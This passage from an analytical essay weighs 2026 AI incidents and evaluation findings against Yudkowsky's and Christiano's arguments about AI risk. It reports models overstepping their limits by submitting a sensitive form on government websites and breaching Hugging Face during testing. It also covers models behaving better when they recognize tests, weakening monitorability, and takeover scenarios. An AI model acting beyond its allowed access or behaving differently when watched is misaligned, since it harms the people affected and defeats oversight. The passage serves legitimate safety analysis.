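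On 9 October Anthropic disclosed another group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. For example, it had submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, notified every government agency involved, and briefed the White House.

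OpenAI had similar trouble. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models breached the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing in July. The breach shows that some of the riskiest behaviour can appear before a model is released. Researchers who evaluate the models are also struggling with rapid development, rising computing costs and abilities that are getting harder to measure.

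Anthropic didn't find the January incident until August, a delay that was tolerable only because the damage was limited. A system able to do irreversible harm could do it in much less than seven months. The delay therefore supports Yudkowsky's argument more directly than the faults themselves do, since Anthropic could at least learn from the faults.

### Tests that a model recognizes

A test is less informative if the model behaves better because it suspects it is being tested. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models did better than Mythos 5. The explanation could be better training or greater awareness of being tested.

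Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves 20 percent of the time when it classifies a situation as real and 1 percent of the time when it classifies it as a test. If it recognizes half of its tests, it will misbehave in 10.5 percent of them. If a later version recognizes 95 percent, the figure falls to about 2 percent, even though its behaviour in real use has not changed.

Anthropic has looked inside its models for cases where awareness of a test shaped a real choice. It found such cases in 43 percent of the records it audited for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36, 35 and 32 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong member cheema complains that the company barely estimated which way those choices changed, or by how much.

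Without that estimate, nobody can say how much of the improvement between versions is real. Some of it probably is, because developers changed the training specifically to remove these faults. People can also monitor what agents do in real use. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI says this is increasingly important because alignment isn't solved. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

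In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic gives its experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in current ones. That reasoning holds only to the extent that lessons from earlier models still apply. Among the limitations, Anthropic lists the possibilities that a model's abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" and that models recognize tests more often than it believes. These are close to items 12 and 13 of *AGI Ruin*, but Anthropic treats them as uncertainties, while Yudkowsky expects them to be fatal.

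### How careful are the institutions?

The claim that people reason too poorly to succeed with only one attempt was once based mostly on experiments with individuals, many of them students. By late 2026, there was direct evidence about the organizations that would make the attempt.

Some of it is encouraging. Anthropic published its failures and widened its search after missing one. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 also raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents, which an overconfident organization might have explained away.

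But the mistakes were often ordinary. In all four incidents Anthropic examined in September, someone had misconfigured the test, so a model meant to be offline had internet access. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, which was its standard practice for cyber tests at the time. Specialists in AI safety had designed or approved these arrangements, which failed without anyone having to outwit the specialists.

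Outside checks are also limited. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages. It removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, but a review that the company can block is still a weak safeguard.

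Governments mostly reacted after something had gone wrong. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the October disclosures prompted the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems. Three days after the disclosures, AISI acknowledged in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that progress had outpaced several risk management practices. It offered to help the industry develop standards and said it wasn't trying to impose requirements.

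Christiano had expected something like this in 2022. He thought companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it before it was too late. In 2019 he had given humanity even odds of rising to a new challenge with very high stakes, but the COVID pandemic made him less hopeful.

All this supports the claim that institutions aren't careful enough to succeed reliably on a first attempt. It is better evidence than the bias experiments because it concerns the actual work. But it doesn't show that institutions would almost certainly fail. They improved their precautions after each incident, and some of those improvements will be in place for a later, more dangerous system. One of the DeepMind commenters also pointed out that developers could hold back a system's abilities until they get alignment right, although competition makes this harder.

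Yudkowsky and Christiano have both made wrong predictions. Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky had predicted that physicists wouldn't find the Higgs boson, and had expected real AI to come from a small group instead of a large industry. But Christiano lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics. He had said that losing might move him to a 50 percent chance of a sudden takeoff. If two people who have thought about the subject for so long can both be this wrong, extreme confidence in either direction looks hard to justify.

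### Christiano's warning

In an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the danger from misaligned AI at roughly 10 percent, and higher if AI came soon. He thought very good preparation might cut this to 5 percent. In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, he wrote that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking power from humanity. He also thought there was probably no reward that people would be happy to have an arbitrarily intelligent AI maximize.

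The concern about rewards is closest to the 2008 argument about labelled examples. Hibbard's imaginary machine would have manufactured smiles because smiles earned its reward. The concern also depends on the old claim that intelligence doesn't bring good values, since otherwise a clever enough AI would on its own stop chasing a bad reward. But it doesn't require a single AI that rewrites itself overnight. Christiano expected AI to improve itself gradually, by doing research much as humans do, and still thought that a takeover might look like an abrupt coup.

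His warning doesn't depend on value being fragile, because a model that seized power to protect its score would be dangerous even if slightly wrong values were harmless. It also doesn't depend on human values being complex, because developers could want something simple and still reward a proxy for it. The premise about a single attempt matters to his warning mainly because people might not be able to undo a takeover. He accepted that premise in the essay where he called several of Yudkowsky's other claims wildly overconfident.
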